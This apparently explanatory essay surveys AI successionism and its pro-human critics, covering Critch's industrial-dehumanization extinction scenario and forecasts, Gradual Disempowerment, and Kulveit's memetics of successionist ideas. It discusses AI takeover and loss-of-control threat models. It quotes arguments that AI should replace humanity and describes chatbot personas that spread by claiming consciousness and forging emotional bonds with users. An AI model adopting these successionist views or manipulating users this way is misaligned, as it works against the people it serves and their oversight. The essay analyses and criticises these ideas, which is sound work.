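# Critiques of AI successionism: Andrew Critch, Jan Kulveit and the case for loyalty to humanity

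## What is AI successionism, and who are its pro-human critics?

AI successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity would be acceptable, desirable or inevitable. The name is recent, but people in the technology industry have argued over the idea for years. The best-known argument took place at Elon Musk's birthday celebration in 2015, where Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms. According to a Business Insider report quoted in blogger Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human." The disagreement apparently ended their friendship.

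Page's word (usually spelled "speciesist") comes from debates about animals and means someone who favours a being because of its species. The accusation assumes an impartial standpoint, from which a future is judged by the total value in it, no matter who enjoys that value. Musk answered from a partial standpoint, from which people give extra weight to their own people or kind, in his case humanity. He did not deny being a speciesist, but he denied that it was a fault. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Alignment and succession: the ideology of successionism*, contains a blunt defence of the same attitude: you may have goals "just because you have them", and you need not prove to anyone that your own survival is optimal.

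### The argument for replacement

The successionist argument begins with the claim that a life's worth depends on what goes on inside the mind, above all experience, whether that mind runs on neurons or chips. The writer David Shapiro no longer believes that AI should succeed humanity, but in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) he still sees merit in this claim. He writes that, souls and magic aside, humans are organic machines, and that nothing in science or engineering guarantees they will stay ahead of the machines they build.

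The next claim is that AI minds could hold more value than human ones. Shapiro draws on *Life 3.0*, a book by the physicist Max Tegmark that sorts living things by how much of themselves they can change. An insect can change almost nothing, a human can change what it knows, and a machine could change its hardware too. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that happens to be carrying it. Sigal Samuel heard him speak at a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025, and reported the talk in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). On this view, if AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of experience that humans cannot imagine, there is no obvious reason not to let it.

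Suppose the worth of a future is the sum of the value in all the lives it contains. If AI minds would contribute at least as much value as humans, a world of only AI minds is worth at least as much as a world of only humans, and an impartial judge should see no loss in replacing the human world with the AI one.

That conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because a world containing both would be worth A + H, which is more than either alone. To argue that humans ought to make way, a successionist needs a further premise, such as that AI minds would get more value from the land and energy humans use. The size of A is also unknown. Alexander points out that consciousness might accompany only a few of the many possible ways of processing information, in which case a very capable AI could have no inner life and A would be close to zero. He would also want to know whether the successors were distinct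 individuals and whether they cared about art and philosophy for their own sake.

Many successionists also claim that AI will replace humanity whatever anyone thinks of it. According to Business Insider, the website of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began in 2022 and wants AI developed as fast as possible, describes "technocapitalistic progress" as inevitable. This forecast doesn't support the moral argument, because a person could be certain that AI will replace humanity and think that terrible, or could welcome the idea and think it will never happen.

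### Three definitions

Writers use the word "successionism" in different ways. Andrew Critch defines it most narrowly, as foreseeing that AI will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes and accepting that. Critch is a mathematician by training and a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. He also runs HealthcareAgents, a company that uses AI to gather patients' medical records and research their health questions. He adopted the term, "for lack of a better" one, in a 2024 essay, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. The essay explains how his worry about extinction led him to work in healthcare. He thinks that a minority's acceptance of replacement by AI could steer the economy away from serving humans at all.

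Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, focuses more on ideologies than on private attitudes. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), he describes successionist ideologies as those that present the replacement of humanity as "some combination of desirable, heroic, or inevitable outcome". He mostly discusses why such ideas spread and deliberately sets aside whether they are true, though he says he finds them "both false and dangerous".

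In Vox, Samuel defines successionists as people who think AI is humanity's "rightful heir" and the next step in cosmic evolution. She says they consider it wrong to hold AIs back, or even to align them with human values, because AIs could become our moral superiors. They would hand over the world to AIs even if humans went extinct as a result.

Someone can fit one of these three definitions and not another. An executive who expects AI to wipe out humanity in thirty years but keeps building it for the money is a successionist by Critch's definition. He is not one by Samuel's, since he does not think AI is humanity's rightful heir, and he fits Kulveit's only if he tells himself a story in which the outcome is fine or unavoidable. Someone who hopes AI will inherit the Earth in a thousand years fits Samuel's and Kulveit's definitions but not Critch's, because nobody now alive would see it happen.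 A fatalist who takes no pleasure in the prospect but has made peace with dying in it fits Critch's and Kulveit's but not Samuel's. Critch's estimate that between 1% and 10% of AI developers are at ease with human extinction is therefore not an estimate of the size of the movement Samuel describes.

### Handover, loss of control and self-transformation

People often confuse succession with several other futures that resemble it. A researcher from one of the major AI companies described a clear case of succession to Samuel over drinks after Faggella's symposium. He said he would be content for humans not to survive at all, because developers had trained the AIs on human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

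In a handover, humans give AI control over major decisions and may well survive. Ruxandra Teslo opens *Handing over humanity* (2026) with a conversation she had in San Francisco with someone who builds AI at a big lab. He expected a benevolent, or hopefully benevolent, AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he could see no other once superintelligence arrived, and he thought it much better than everyone dying. He sounds like a fatalist, but humans survive in the future he describes. Others plan for a handover. In "Plan A" of the scenario *AI 2040*, as the philosopher Émile Torres describes it in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), people willingly transfer all power to AIs they have reason to trust. A handover could still end in succession, since humans without power would depend on the goodwill of whatever held it.

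Loss of control differs from both because nobody chooses it. The standard illustration, which Alexander retells, is an AI built to make paperclips that kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Humans are gone and AI remains, as in succession, but no one accepted the result beforehand and many would have fought it. Critch forecasts a 35% chance of extinction through loss of control and a further 50% chance of extinction that some humans go along with. If people lose control of an AI and it then builds an economy with no place for humans, he counts the resulting extinction as loss of control, because by then humans can no longer prevent it.

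Lastly, humans might change themselves into something else. In 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it, and then said yes. But he added that he wanted technology to let people "change your heart and change your mind and change your whole body", as Torres recounts in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025). The resulting being would be Thiel himself or a descendant of his, rather than a machine built from scratch.

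This path may not stay separate from succession for long. Alexander doubts that humans and AI will merge by default. People have never merged with their swords or their laptops, and chess suggests that a partnership between humans and AI would not last. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess engine could beat an engine alone, but now the human adds nothing.

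### Torres's objection to the term

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, published on 6 October 2026, Torres argues that the word "successionism" does harm because readers who hear only about successionists will suppose that nobody else in Silicon Valley wants our species to disappear. Many people there reject the idea of autonomous AIs displacing humans "like an invasive species", but want transformed humans to take over, such as people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. Torres regards both groups as "pro-extinctionists" who disagree only about who should replace us.

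Torres breaks the programme into two steps, first creating or becoming a new posthuman species and then replacing humanity with it. Some people endorse only the first step, a position Torres calls the "coexistence view". Torres does not think coexistence can work, because those in charge of a posthuman world would have no use for ordinary humans and would want the resources they consume.

Torres is right about the vocabulary. Someone can oppose AI heirs without siding with biological humans, and a label that picks out only opponents of AI heirs can mislead. The objection applies to some definitions more than others. Critch counts people who would sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future as successionists, so he already includes some of those Torres finds missing. The charge of "pro-extinctionism" is harder to defend. One of Torres's examples is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who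 has written that digital copies of human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. The accusation therefore depends on a prediction of how posthumans would treat the rest of us. Even if that prediction is correct and Amodei's hopes would end badly for ordinary humans, it doesn't follow that he wants them gone.

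### Musk's "biological bootloader"

On 5 October 2026, the day before Torres's article appeared, Musk posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer by loading the operating system, and it does nothing after that.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, took Musk's post to mean that he was ready to replace humans with machines, and called it terrifying. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that Musk's endgame was finally clear. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, which competes with Musk's AI business, took Musk to be claiming that "we are building a successor species". Torres collected all three reactions. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) presented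 the post more mildly, as a new version of an old warning from a man who still had concerns about AI safety.

Musk did give this warning years ago. In August 2014, as Ginevra Davis recalls in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* (2026), he wrote that he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. His quarrel with Page followed a year later. Musk later told Axios that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI, which is self-transformation as a means of survival. He now describes as success what he dreaded in 2014, and that change of tone is the firmest conclusion the post supports. The metaphor does suggest that humans have no further role once they have done their job, but one sentence on social media is weak evidence of the future Musk wants. He did not say that humans should die or lose power, and billions of people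 could still live on Earth in a galaxy full of AI.

### The pro-human camp

Musk called himself pro-human in 2015, and his critics in 2026 would call themselves that too. The label covers a loose group of people who oppose replacing humanity but disagree about much else.

The critics disagree most visibly about transhumanism, the project of using technology to remake the human body and mind. Critch doesn't object to people who want to become cyborgs, but he considers it unnecessary and disloyal to sacrifice humanity for that purpose. One commenter on his essay sees enhancement as the only plausible way to keep up with AI. The commenter proposes that a few volunteers become cyborgs and, some years later, purely digital humans, while the unenhanced majority live as something like wards of the state. The commenter believes this would preserve human autonomy. Torres, whose "pro-human manifesto"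 argues that ordinary humans would not last long beside posthumans, would presumably say it leads to extinction.

Samuel stands somewhere between them. She says the most common pro-human response is to value only humans as they are now, and to let technology cure disease but not augment the species. As an example, she quotes Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), which calls on people to "remain profoundly human". She finds this response inadequate because humans have always changed. Farming, for instance, changed the human diet, which in turn reshaped the human jaw. She wants a new humanism that can help people decide which changes to welcome and which to refuse.

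Pro-human critics also differ on the moral standing of AI. Some deny that an AI could ever be a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake. Kulveit considers such flat denials unsound and expects them to fail in practice once AIs begin to plead their own case. He can accept that an AI might be a moral patient without endorsing succession, because a being may deserve moral consideration without deserving to inherit the world, just as a neighbour's interests matter but do not entitle him to your house. Kulveit also does not rule out ever handing over control. If humans first became far wiser, individually and together, and then chose on reflection to give up control, he would regard that as very different from the handover now in prospect.

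## How does Critch think acceptance of replacement could end humanity?

Critch thinks humanity is more likely to die out through a slow change in the economy than through an AI revolt. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, the October 2024 essay in which he adopted the term "successionism", he calls this industrial dehumanization. Companies automate one industry after another until the economy no longer needs or serves people. A minority who accept that humanity will not survive help this happen and gain power as it does.

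### From obedient machines to extinction

The chain begins with AGI that does what its users tell it. Critch assumes that humanity did not lose control of AGI when it arrived, and that AGI can now perform every kind of human labour on request.

He then divides the economy in two. The machine economy contains the industries needed to build and maintain machines, such as mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy contains the industries that serve humans but not machines, such as healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment. Today the machine economy depends on people, who work in it and buy much of what it makes. AGI could end that dependence. An automated mine could sell ore to an automated factory, which could sell digging machines back to the mine. Once enough industries trade with one another in this way, they can keep going with no human workers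 or customers.

Critch expects between 1% and 10% of humans to knowingly tolerate this shift and to grow more powerful because of it. He doesn't explain why it would make them more powerful, but competition is a plausible reason. An owner willing to automate everything, whatever the effect on people, can expand faster than one who holds back. The machine economy would then take more and more of the land, energy and materials that people need to live. Machines need neither farmland nor breathable air, so their owners would have no commercial reason to protect either. Critch names pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as possible causes of death. The people who tolerated the shift would die too, and AI systems would take their places.

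The last step of Critch's argument, from a shrinking human economy to extinction, is the least developed. Economic decline would make people poor, but killing everyone would take much more. Critch doesn't work out how pollution or scarcity would kill the last survivors. His argument requires the machine economy to grow large enough to damage the whole planet, with nobody both able and willing to stop it.

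Much technical safety research aims to make AI reliably do what its operators intend. Critch welcomes this work as a defence against loss of control, but it does not stop the chain of events he describes, because the operators still choose the orders. If a company's owner tells a perfectly obedient AGI to expand a smelter whose fumes are poisoning a nearby town, it will expand the smelter. Developers could instead build AI that refuses such orders, but someone would have to make every developer do so, including those who don't mind if humanity dies out.

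There would also be no single machine to switch off. Critch calls the process "multipolar", meaning that many people, companies and AIs drive it and none of them is in charge. He concluded around 2016 that researchers would neglect multipolar risks because they are hard to turn into concrete problems.

### Six attitudes that lead to acceptance

Critch lists six attitudes that can bring someone to accept extinction:

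- Egoism or tribalism: people who expect to die someday anyway may care more about their own goals, or their group's, than about humanity. He compares them to tobacco companies that get rich by making others sick.
- Shortsightedness: people may fix on a near-term goal and ignore what follows, like oil executives who do nothing about global warming.
- Misanthropy: people may think humanity harmful or evil, perhaps because of what it has done to the environment or to other species, and want it punished.
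- Sacrificial transhumanism: people may think a transhumanist future is worth the loss of humanity.
- Sacrificial romanticism with AI: people who love an AI partner may come to find it beautiful to die, or for everyone to die, in the partner's favour.
- Sacrificial "AI parentism": people may see AIs as humanity's children and regard our disappearance as the normal passing of a generation.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, has compared AI to children. Frank Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports that Sutton, speaking to the *Wall Street Journal*, asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Sutton also thought it "would be OK" for humans to give way if they were really holding the universe back. He was discussing a hypothetical case, whereas Critch's definition requires a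 person to foresee extinction within our lifetimes and accept it.

Critch includes egoists and shortsighted people because they would make the same decisions as a believer in successionism, even if they have never heard of it and have no opinion about the worth of AI. A commenter on the essay proposed adding people who come to think that AIs deserve moral concern and campaign for their rights. The commenter thought these people had virtuous motives and might be right about AI, so it is unclear how many of them would accept human extinction.

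People with different attitudes can work together without saying which one they hold. A company's founder might want to be rich, while its chief engineer despises humanity and its main investor thinks of AIs as his children. All three would vote to build the next automated factory without needing to discuss why. Critch expects temporary alliances of this kind, in which people with one motive also provide cover for people with another. He described something similar in 2023, arguing that people agree that consciousness is valuable but use the word for quite different mental processes.

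### The forecast

In October 2024, Critch gave a 20% chance that AGI would arrive in 2025, which it did not, and an 80% chance that it would arrive before the end of 2029.

Critch put 35% on humanity losing control of one of the first AGIs and dying out as a result. Most of that (28 percentage points) was for extinction becoming unavoidable before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040. He put another 50% on extinction through industrial dehumanization. Most of that (40 points) was for extinction becoming unavoidable between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. He counts the two outcomes separately, so they add up to 85%, leaving a 15% chance of survival.

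Dehumanization becomes a threat only if humanity first escapes loss of control, and in those cases the risk is higher than 50%. Humanity has a 65% chance of escaping loss of control, so the chance of then dying from dehumanization is 0.50 ÷ 0.65, or about 77%. Completely solving the control problem would therefore lower the total risk only from 85% to 77%, assuming dehumanization were just as likely in the futures this saved. Preventing dehumanization would lower it to 35%. This largely explains why Critch spends most of his week on healthcare and only a day or a day and a half on the control problem.

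Most AI researchers are far less pessimistic than Critch, whose 85% estimate covers extinction alone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience at that event, a Harvard event on AI risk, gave a mean of 50.5% before it began, though people who attend such events are probably more worried than most.

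Critch's overall estimate has been fairly steady. In May 2023 he put the risk at about 80%, with roughly 20% from a single runaway AI and 50% from the interactions of many. A month after the 2024 essay, he debated Liron Shapira, a podcast host who expects humanity to end faster. The description of Doom Debates' *Andrew Critch vs. Liron Shapira* (2024) repeats the 85% estimate and presents Critch as thinking that humanity will avoid a runaway superintelligence but die out slowly. That overstates his confidence, because he thought loss of control was less likely than dehumanization but still gave it a better than one in three chance.

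### How many people accept extinction?

Critch bases his forecast that 1% to 10% of humans will tolerate dehumanization partly on what he has heard from AI developers. He thinks more than 1% of them, and maybe as many as 10%, are already comfortable with causing human extinction to achieve other goals. He bases this estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues. He writes that many of them told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

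Conversations like these are useful evidence that the attitude exists, since few people would admit to it in public, but they are a poor way to measure how common it is. If Critch had talked to 300 developers, his range would run from 3 people to 30. He did not choose them at random, and someone known for worrying about extinction may hear more provocative opinions about it than most people do. Other colleagues may have kept quiet. Some of those who spoke up may have meant the distant future, which would not make them successionists by his definition.

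Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, gave the *Wall Street Journal* a similar account. He described AI researchers who think a "mind virus" makes people favour humans over AI. According to Landymore, he added that the number who believe humans should get out of the way is small, but that they hold very influential positions. Lanier knows the industry well, but he too is reporting his impressions, and "small" could mean 1% or much less.

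Attendance at the symposiums organised by Faggella, who compared humanity to a torch, shows where some sympathisers work. Samuel reported in Vox that the New York meeting drew people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape US government AI policy. An earlier meeting in San Francisco had about 100 attendees, according to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025), a summary by Today's General Counsel of a Wired report.

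However, not everyone who attended agreed with successionism. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went to the New York meeting to argue that AI should remain a tool. Other guests wanted to merge with AI, and some did not accept the label "successionist". Faggella told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. The theme of the San Francisco meeting was also milder than human extinction. In an extract from Wired's report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, Faggella describes an intelligence so wise that "you would gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, determine life's future. A person could want that handover and still expect humans to survive it.

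*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) states that ideas of AI succession have gradually gained momentum, but it cites Samuel's article for this rather than new evidence. It also mentions Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion around an AI godhead. This example shows that such ideas are not new, but it is little evidence of how many people hold them.

A survey on whether AI developers would accept extinction could be better evidence than anecdotes, but there seems to be none. Researchers in the 2023 survey estimated how likely extinction was, and one who answered 50% might have been horrified by the prospect. The evidence so far supports the claim that some people at leading AI companies accept or welcome replacement, but the only support for the upper figure of 10% is Critch's word. Still, his argument depends less on their number than on their power. A few people who control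 large companies could do more to dehumanize the economy than thousands of junior engineers with the same opinions.

### Industries that need humans

Critch's remedy is to keep the human economy rich and politically strong. Economists call it "regulatory capture" when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve it instead of the public. Critch wants humanity to act as a special interest group and gain this kind of influence against machines. Companies that make money by caring for people would have a commercial reason to lobby for laws that keep people alive and well. These companies would also need to gain enough from AI over the next five years or so for humans to keep pace with machines.

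This is a change from 2023, when a reader asked Critch whether he had a story of how humanity could survive. He said he did not, but his best guess was a global system of rules or norms to limit computing. In 2024 he still wanted governments to require human involvement in industry and to ban fully automated AI research, a ban he saw as the main defence against loss of control. He also wanted social movements that help people enjoy being alive and delight in others' happiness. But he thought his readers were neglecting business. He argued that releasing ChatGPT as a product had done far more to make people take AI seriously than all the reports written about it.

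He prefers healthcare to the other human industries because it adds healthy years to people's lives and forces developers to work out how an AI can look after people while respecting their autonomy and consent. It is also less likely to alarm a rival country. If the United States or China became much better at education or entertainment, the other might fear propaganda, but better hospitals would threaten nobody. Critch runs a healthcare company, so he has an interest in this conclusion, and he lists the company among his reasons. He adds that he would find the work worthwhile even if humanity failed to save itself.

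In March 2026, Critch argued in *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* that some people who campaign about AI risk are stirring up enmity, which can lead to conflict and then catastrophe. By that reasoning, treating successionists as enemies could make things worse, since he thinks armed conflict is one way a dehumanized economy might kill people.

### Objections to the remedy

A commenter on the 2024 essay asked how humans could sustain regulatory capture without economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch agreed that they could not. He replied that humans must keep some power over machines to avoid extinction, and that healthcare is one area where they still have it, because they are its end consumers. He put the chance of success at around 15%, which is his entire estimate of humanity's chance of survival.

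Patients matter to healthcare companies because they, their employers or their governments pay the bills. If AGI did all the work, most people would have no wages, and governments could no longer tax them. Patients would then need to own part of the machine economy or live on taxes from it, and Critch's reply, though candid, does not explain how they would secure either.

The same commenter doubted there would be time for a slow extinction, because AI able to run the whole economy could also make weapons that kill everyone quickly. Critch accepted this for the near term, writing that if all humans were dead by 2035, loss of control would be the most likely cause. The slower process he described could run until 2050.

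Another commenter pointed out that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power. On this view, the obstacle is that people may not agree they are heading for extinction or know which policies would prevent it. AI could help with both, and a process lasting many years would leave time to use it. This is a serious objection to Critch's argument, and his replies under the essay do not address it. If 5% of the boats in a fishery ignore the catch limits, they can ruin it for everyone only if nobody enforces the limits. Likewise, a minority of 1% to 10% could defeat the majority only if governments failed to restrain it or its members already controlled the governments.

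A third commenter argued that machines can multiply so quickly that anything specific to humans will soon be comparatively tiny and easy to ignore. Humans would then survive only if some of the machines' power worked on their behalf. Critch does not address this in his replies either. A small human economy need not be fatal, since a thousandth of an enormous economy could still feed and provide medical care for everyone. The danger is political, because an interest group that shrinks to a thousandth of the economy will struggle to outbid its rivals for influence, and Critch's remedy relies on that kind of influence.

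### Could it happen without successionists?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes a closely related argument that humans could lose their influence over the world without anyone wanting it. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, and people have less leverage to demand it. A manager who cares about humanity may still replace staff with AI for fear of a competitor who already has. Losses in one area also spread to others, as when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to change the law.

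Most of the steps in Critch's chain could happen without successionists, because competition alone could automate industries, enlarge the machine economy and deprive the human one of resources. Successionists matter most later, once the damage is obvious. People who want humanity to survive would then have a strong reason to agree on limits, but successionists would refuse to join them or work to undermine the agreement. Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that people would still have enough power by then to impose limits, even if everyone wanted to.

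Critch's broad list of attitudes narrows the difference. An egoist who automates his company for profit behaves like the frightened manager, but the egoist foresees extinction and accepts it, while the manager may not foresee it or may see no way to stop it alone. If most people driving the process are like the manager, teaching them to value humanity will achieve little, because they already do. Laws that bind their competitors would help more, and Critch's plan for a politically powerful human economy could help pass them.

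The two explanations can both be true. David Krueger, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI companies keep racing because they expect someone else to build the technology if they don't, and because they want to make a lot of money. He added, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that some people also want to see AI replace humanity as the next step in evolution. His co-author David Duvenaud does not think that removing such people would leave an obvious way forward. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he says that nobody has yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI.

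## Why does Kulveit think successionist ideas spread among technologists?

Critch describes six attitudes among people who might accept human extinction. Kulveit tries to explain how people come to think that way and why the idea would spread among those who build AI. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, posted in October 2025, he argues that AI progress is painful to think about, and that ideas that ease this pain will spread whether or not they are true.

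Kulveit works at Charles University in Prague and used to research phase transitions and networks as a physicist. He studies ideologies in a similar way, following populations of ideas and largely ignoring what individual thinkers meant.

### From prediction errors to ideologies

Kulveit starts from predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts what we will sense and tries to reduce its errors. People keep ideas that help reduce these errors, such as the idea that dark clouds mean rain.

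Errors can also arise between two of the brain's own models. In reply to a reader, Kulveit said that the upper levels of the brain's model mostly predict what lower levels contain, and only indirectly what the senses report. If two upper-level models make contradictory predictions and the person cannot drop either, an error remains. Kulveit identifies this error with cognitive dissonance, the tension of holding conflicting beliefs. Kaaronen (2018), in *A Theory of Predictive Dissonance*, had already connected predictive processing with cognitive dissonance, arguing that dissonance can occur at every level from perception to abstract thought.

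People constantly recombine memes, which are ideas or stories that they copy from one another and change in the process. Most of the results don't spread, but occasionally one relieves a tension that many people share, and they repeat it. Kulveit compares this to a vast search that nobody directs. He thinks that if the shared tension is strong enough, some memeplex (a set of memes that spread together, such as an ideology) is bound to turn up that relieves it, though he is unsure which one.

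Kulveit does not claim that all ideas spread this way. People pass on the rule to stop at red lights because it is useful, and many religions spread because they tell believers to convert others.

### Five tensions and a story that relieves them

Kulveit finds five sources of tension around AI:

- The builder's dilemma: most people who make AI more capable know the basic argument that humans might not stay in control of much more powerful minds. They speed up the work anyway, and they also want to be the heroes of their own stories.
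- Obsolescence: people grieve in advance for a world in which human skill, choice and achievement matter less.
- Existential risk: the thought of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is dreadful, so people look for reasons to play it down or see it differently.
- The wrong side of history: people want to be on the winning side, so they feel pressure to embrace whatever looks inevitable.
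- Faith in progress: the past few centuries have taught people that technology makes life better, and warnings about AI contradict this.

A story relieves all five if its believers can think that working on AI makes them heroes, that they are on the right side of history, and that the future will be good.

One reader objected that only a small minority of people both work in AI and accept that it is dangerous, so few have any dissonance to resolve. Another reader replied that this objection applies only to the builder's dilemma, and guessed that the five tensions together affect more than a minority of the population. An illustrator who has never written code, for example, can still dread becoming obsolete. But the builder's dilemma is the only one of the five that applies especially to technologists.

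### How successionism could help a worried engineer

Suppose an engineer thinks AI may well end humanity, and her job is to make AI more capable. She also thinks of herself as a good person, and good people don't help to end humanity.

Leon Festinger, the psychologist who proposed dissonance theory in the 1950s, measured a conflict like the engineer's by weighing the beliefs that clash with a choice against those that fit it, with important beliefs counting for more. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* gives the example of someone who objects strongly to the meat industry but eats pork chops at a family dinner. The pleasant dinner fits the choice, and the objection clashes with it. The engineer's good salary and interesting work fit her choice of job, but the possible death of everyone clashes with it, so her dissonance should be severe.

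Someone who works on AGI and fears she is doing something terrible could resolve the conflict by quitting, but she might have to give up her career. It would be easier to change a belief, and Kulveit mentions some popular justifications that would help. She could decide that the risk is not that high, and so no longer believe she is doing anything terrible. Or she could decide that it is better for the good guys to develop AGI, which lets her keep believing in the danger while thinking that her work reduces it.

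A technologist may believe that AI will end humanity and that she is bringing that day closer. Kulveit thinks successionism lets her keep both beliefs and change only her opinion of the outcome. If replacement by AI is the next step in evolution, she can see herself as helping to bring about something magnificent.

Successionism also withstands new evidence about the risk unusually well. If she became persuaded that the risk was 50% and not 5%, she could no longer call it low, and she might doubt that her company's good intentions would make enough difference. As a successionist, she would not have to revise her view. But most people find human extinction repugnant, which makes successionism much harder to adopt, and Kulveit calls it less common than the other solutions.

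### The ideas successionists reuse

Kulveit thinks successionist ideologies mostly remix older material, which he sorts into four groups by how it relieves the tension.

Some successionist arguments devalue humanity. If people are cruel, irrational and bound to suffer, losing them seems less tragic. Faggella wrote on Twitter that "if it's dumb apes forever thats a dumbass ending for earth life". Kulveit also points to collective guilt over the environment and animals, which people can twist into the claim that replacing us would be fair.

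Other ideas raise the status of AI. People who grew up admiring civil-rights activists may be uneasy about anything that resembles bigotry against digital minds. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form". Sutton has said that "we don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled". Kulveit also includes arguments from physics in this group. Guillaume Verdon, who helped found effective accelerationism under the name Beff Jezos, wrote that "the universe exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy. Kulveit uses this as an example of how most people struggle to tell a sound argument about value from an impressive one. Even if Verdon is right about the physics, the likelihood of such a future doesn't make it good.

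Kulveit thinks claims of inevitability help successionist ideas spread because they make human obsolescence feel like destiny rather than defeat. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded a company that aims to automate all work, wrote that people can decide only whether to "hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or leave it to someone else. Kulveit observes that nearly all genocidal ideologies have claimed to know where history was going.

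The last group celebrates power and the victory of the strong over the weak. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", the investor Marc Andreessen paraphrases Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, a co-author of the Fascist Manifesto, and writes, "We are not victims, we are conquerors." Kulveit thinks that people who know fascism only as cartoon villainy struggle to recognise its ideas when they are put in modern language.

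These quotations show that the ideas successionism draws on are circulating, but not that every writer quoted wants AI to replace humanity. In the same passage, Andreessen insists that humans will always be the masters of technology, which is nearly the opposite view.

### Chatbots as carriers

Until recently, ideas needed human minds to spread, but chatbots can now pass them on too. Kulveit describes two pressures on the personas that chatbots adopt. Without moderation, the personas that last are those that get time and resources from their users, for instance by claiming to be conscious or forming emotional bonds. These personas often promote partnership between humans and AI, along with grand theories of history. The opposing pressure comes from AI companies, which want assistants that seem harmless and often instruct them to deny being conscious. Kulveit concludes that chatbots spread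 successionist ideas, but usually in softer forms such as claims about AI consciousness and rights. He considers the overall effect unclear.

In *Ontology for AI Cults and Cyborg Egregores* (2025), Kulveit uses the term "cyborg memeplex" for a memeplex that relies substantially on AI to spread. In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026), he explains why such a memeplex could be dangerous. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise and drive out the British. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and some 40,000 people starved. Nobody believes the prophecy today, because it ruined the communities that believed it.

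Diseases face a similar limit, since one that kills its hosts too quickly stops spreading. But a virus that lives mainly in one species can keep spreading however deadly it is to another species that it infects only occasionally. Kulveit argues that ideas which spread mainly among AIs could likewise be disastrous for humans and still thrive. One of his examples is people coming to believe that AIs are our rightful successors and giving them resources. He predicts that losing power "will probably feel fine", because by then we will have a culture that explains why it is good.

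A reader replied that this argument proves too much, since most of the world's ideas can spread without any Xhosa believers, yet there are now more than nine million Xhosa. Ideas that don't depend on a group may have no tendency to harm or protect it. Kulveit's argument shows that one safeguard against harmful ideas would disappear, but not that harmful ideas would prevail. That safeguard is already weak against successionism, because someone who believes in replacement today can spend decades spreading the idea before it harms anyone.

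### How solid is the psychology?

Kulveit takes cognitive dissonance for granted, but some of the famous evidence for it is now in doubt. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger and two colleagues reported that members of a UFO cult became more fervent when the flood they had predicted did not come. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Kelly used newly unsealed archives to show that the group had been recruiting before the date, and that afterwards it quickly gave up its beliefs and its leader recanted.

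A large experiment also failed to support a central prediction of cognitive dissonance theory. When people argue against their own opinions, those who feel free to refuse should shift further towards what they wrote, because they cannot tell themselves that they had no choice. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024) tested this with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories and found no significant difference. However, people who wrote essays against their own views did end up with different attitudes from people who wrote a neutral essay.

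Defenders of the theory reject much of the criticism. Harmon-Jones complains that a 2025 *New Yorker* article on the controversy left out objections that two experts had given its author.

Kulveit's account could hold even if Festinger's exact theory is wrong, because it requires only that people prefer beliefs that make an awkward position easier to live with. But he also expects the discomfort to be strong enough to produce new ideologies, and these results give less reason to believe that.

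### Could the same be said of AI safety?

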